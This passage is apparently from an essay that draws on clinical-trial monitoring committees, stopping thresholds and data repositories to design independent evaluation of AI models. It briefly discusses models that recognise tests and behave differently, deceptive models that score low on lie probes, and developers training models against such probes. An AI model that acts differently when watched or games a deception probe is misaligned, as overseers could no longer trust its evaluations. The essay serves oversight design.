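A committee of this kind stopped part of a US government trial in 1989. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors already prescribed the drugs, expecting them to save lives. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Without interim results, the trial would have kept giving patients these two drugs, which were killing some of them.

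Frequent checks also create false alarms. If a drug has no effect and a committee tests for a difference five times during a trial, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" result at least once. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for early looks. Under one common rule, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the committee stops at look *k* of five only if the difference, measured in standard errors, exceeds

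*z*<sub>k</sub> = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

The threshold is 4.56 at the first look and falls to 2.04 at the last, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

An evaluator watching an AI model would look much more often. Suppose it tests each week's alarm total for an unusual rise, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. Over a year, the chance of at least one false warning would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)^52 ≈ 93%

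To bring this down to 5%, the evaluator would have to use a threshold of about 0.1% each week, and would then miss some smaller real increases. The evaluator and the developer could agree on this threshold in advance, so that neither could change it after an unwelcome result.

Committees also protect results from the sponsor. In 2015, Orexigen publicised early results on heart safety for its weight-loss drug Contrave. With a quarter of the planned heart problems and deaths recorded, the drug appeared to reduce them by 41%. With half recorded, the reduction had shrunk to 12% and was no longer statistically significant. The release damaged the trial, which ended early. A developer that saw every score from an outside probe could do different damage by training the model until the scores improved. Sharing only confirmed problems with the developer, and not routine scores, would make that harder.

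Formal independence may not be enough. In a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx that ended in 2000, the monitoring committee saw more deaths and heart problems among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older drug, but let the trial continue. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the risk. Documents from later lawsuits showed that the committee chair's family owned Merck shares and that the chair had agreed to consult for Merck shortly before the first trial ended. The committee may have honestly believed that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts, so these ties don't prove that money influenced its decision, but they gave people good reason to doubt the decision.

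A committee can usually only advise the sponsor, so it matters who else hears the advice. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee told the company and government officials that the figure might rely on outdated data. A government institute published the concern within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The difference was small, but the public learned of the problem because the committee could report to someone besides the company. OpenAI's assessors can take some disputes to a committee of the company's own foundation, which is a weaker check.

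Regulators may also begin to watch trials live. The FDA has a Real-Time Clinical Trials initiative, and Paradigm Health (2026) says it is the initiative's only technology provider. Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus* discusses where continuous regulatory review could speed up drug development. Unlike a monitoring committee, the FDA can order a company to halt a trial.

### Analysing data without taking it away

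Researchers who want patient-level data from an old trial can apply to a repository. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project reviews requests for data from companies including Johnson & Johnson, which gave Yale the power to decide who gets access. Vivli, a non-profit, hosts trials from many companies and universities. Approved researchers often work on a secure remote system, where they can run their own code and export results but can't download patients' records.

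In YODA's first project, the device maker Medtronic handed over its data on a product that helps bones fuse after spinal surgery, and gave up control over the analysis and conclusions. Two independent teams analysed the data and published their results in 2013. They found that the product had little or no meaningful advantage over a standard bone graft, although earlier articles by researchers with financial ties to Medtronic had been much more favourable.

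Few outsiders get deep access to drug companies' data. *EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing*, a guide for academics, divides requesting and using company data into seven steps. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* found that sharing for re-analysis was rare even among companies with sharing policies. An AI developer's promise to consider requests for activations could likewise lead to little access unless someone else decides on the requests and publishes the refusals.

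Dividing drug regulation into the four roles shows how differently the arrangements work:

| Arrangement | Custody | Operation | Reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | The company, with a copy at the FDA | The company, then the FDA | The FDA, with part released later | The FDA can refuse approval or halt a trial |
| Monitoring committee | The sponsor or its contractor | An independent statistician | The committee | The committee advises and the sponsor usually decides |
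| YODA or Vivli | The company or the repository | Approved researchers | The researchers, then readers of their articles | None directly |

The FDA comes closest to holding all four roles. A repository gives outsiders the most freedom to explore trial data, but usually so long after the trial that a warning may come too late for many patients. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a similar delay would make the analysis useful mainly as research.

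### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Drug trials have a related problem, because patients who guess that they are taking the real drug may report feeling better, so researchers try to make the placebo look identical. Jefferson and colleagues found that in 11 Tamiflu studies, the placebo didn't match the drug closely enough to rule out this kind of bias. But the drug itself can't recognise a trial, and a patient's guess doesn't change how it works. AI evaluators therefore need methods that drug trials don't, such as suppressing the model's awareness of the test.

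Fixed endpoints are harder to copy. A death means the same thing in every drug trial, but evaluators still disagree about which statements count as deception. Companies sometimes switched even clear endpoints. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* describes ten negative antidepressant trials that became positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Nobody could have detected this without the FDA's reviews. A developer and an evaluator could at least register the probe, the threshold and the types of lie before a test, so that later changes would be visible.

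The heart trial of 1989 also shows the danger of relying on a substitute for the outcome that matters. The drugs had suppressed irregular heartbeats in all of its patients, yet more of those who stayed on the drugs died than of those given a placebo. A probe's score is also a substitute, and a model with a low score could still be deceptive, especially if its developer had trained it to score low.

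Trial data are also much safer to share than weights. A competitor who stole all the patient records still couldn't make the drug from them, and even if it knew the formula, patents and rules on the use of trial data would delay a copy. The main risk of sharing trial data is to patients' privacy. A thief could use stolen weights immediately and offer them to others without a regulator's approval. The FDA's practice of keeping its own copy of trial data is therefore a poor model for weights, but a reasonable one for test records and selected activations.

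Finally, an approved drug stays the same, so a good trial can remain useful for decades, but a test of an AI model may no longer be valid after the next update. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each audit finding include the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when they no longer hold. For a lie probe, those conditions would include the exact weights, the threshold and whether the developer had trained against the probe.
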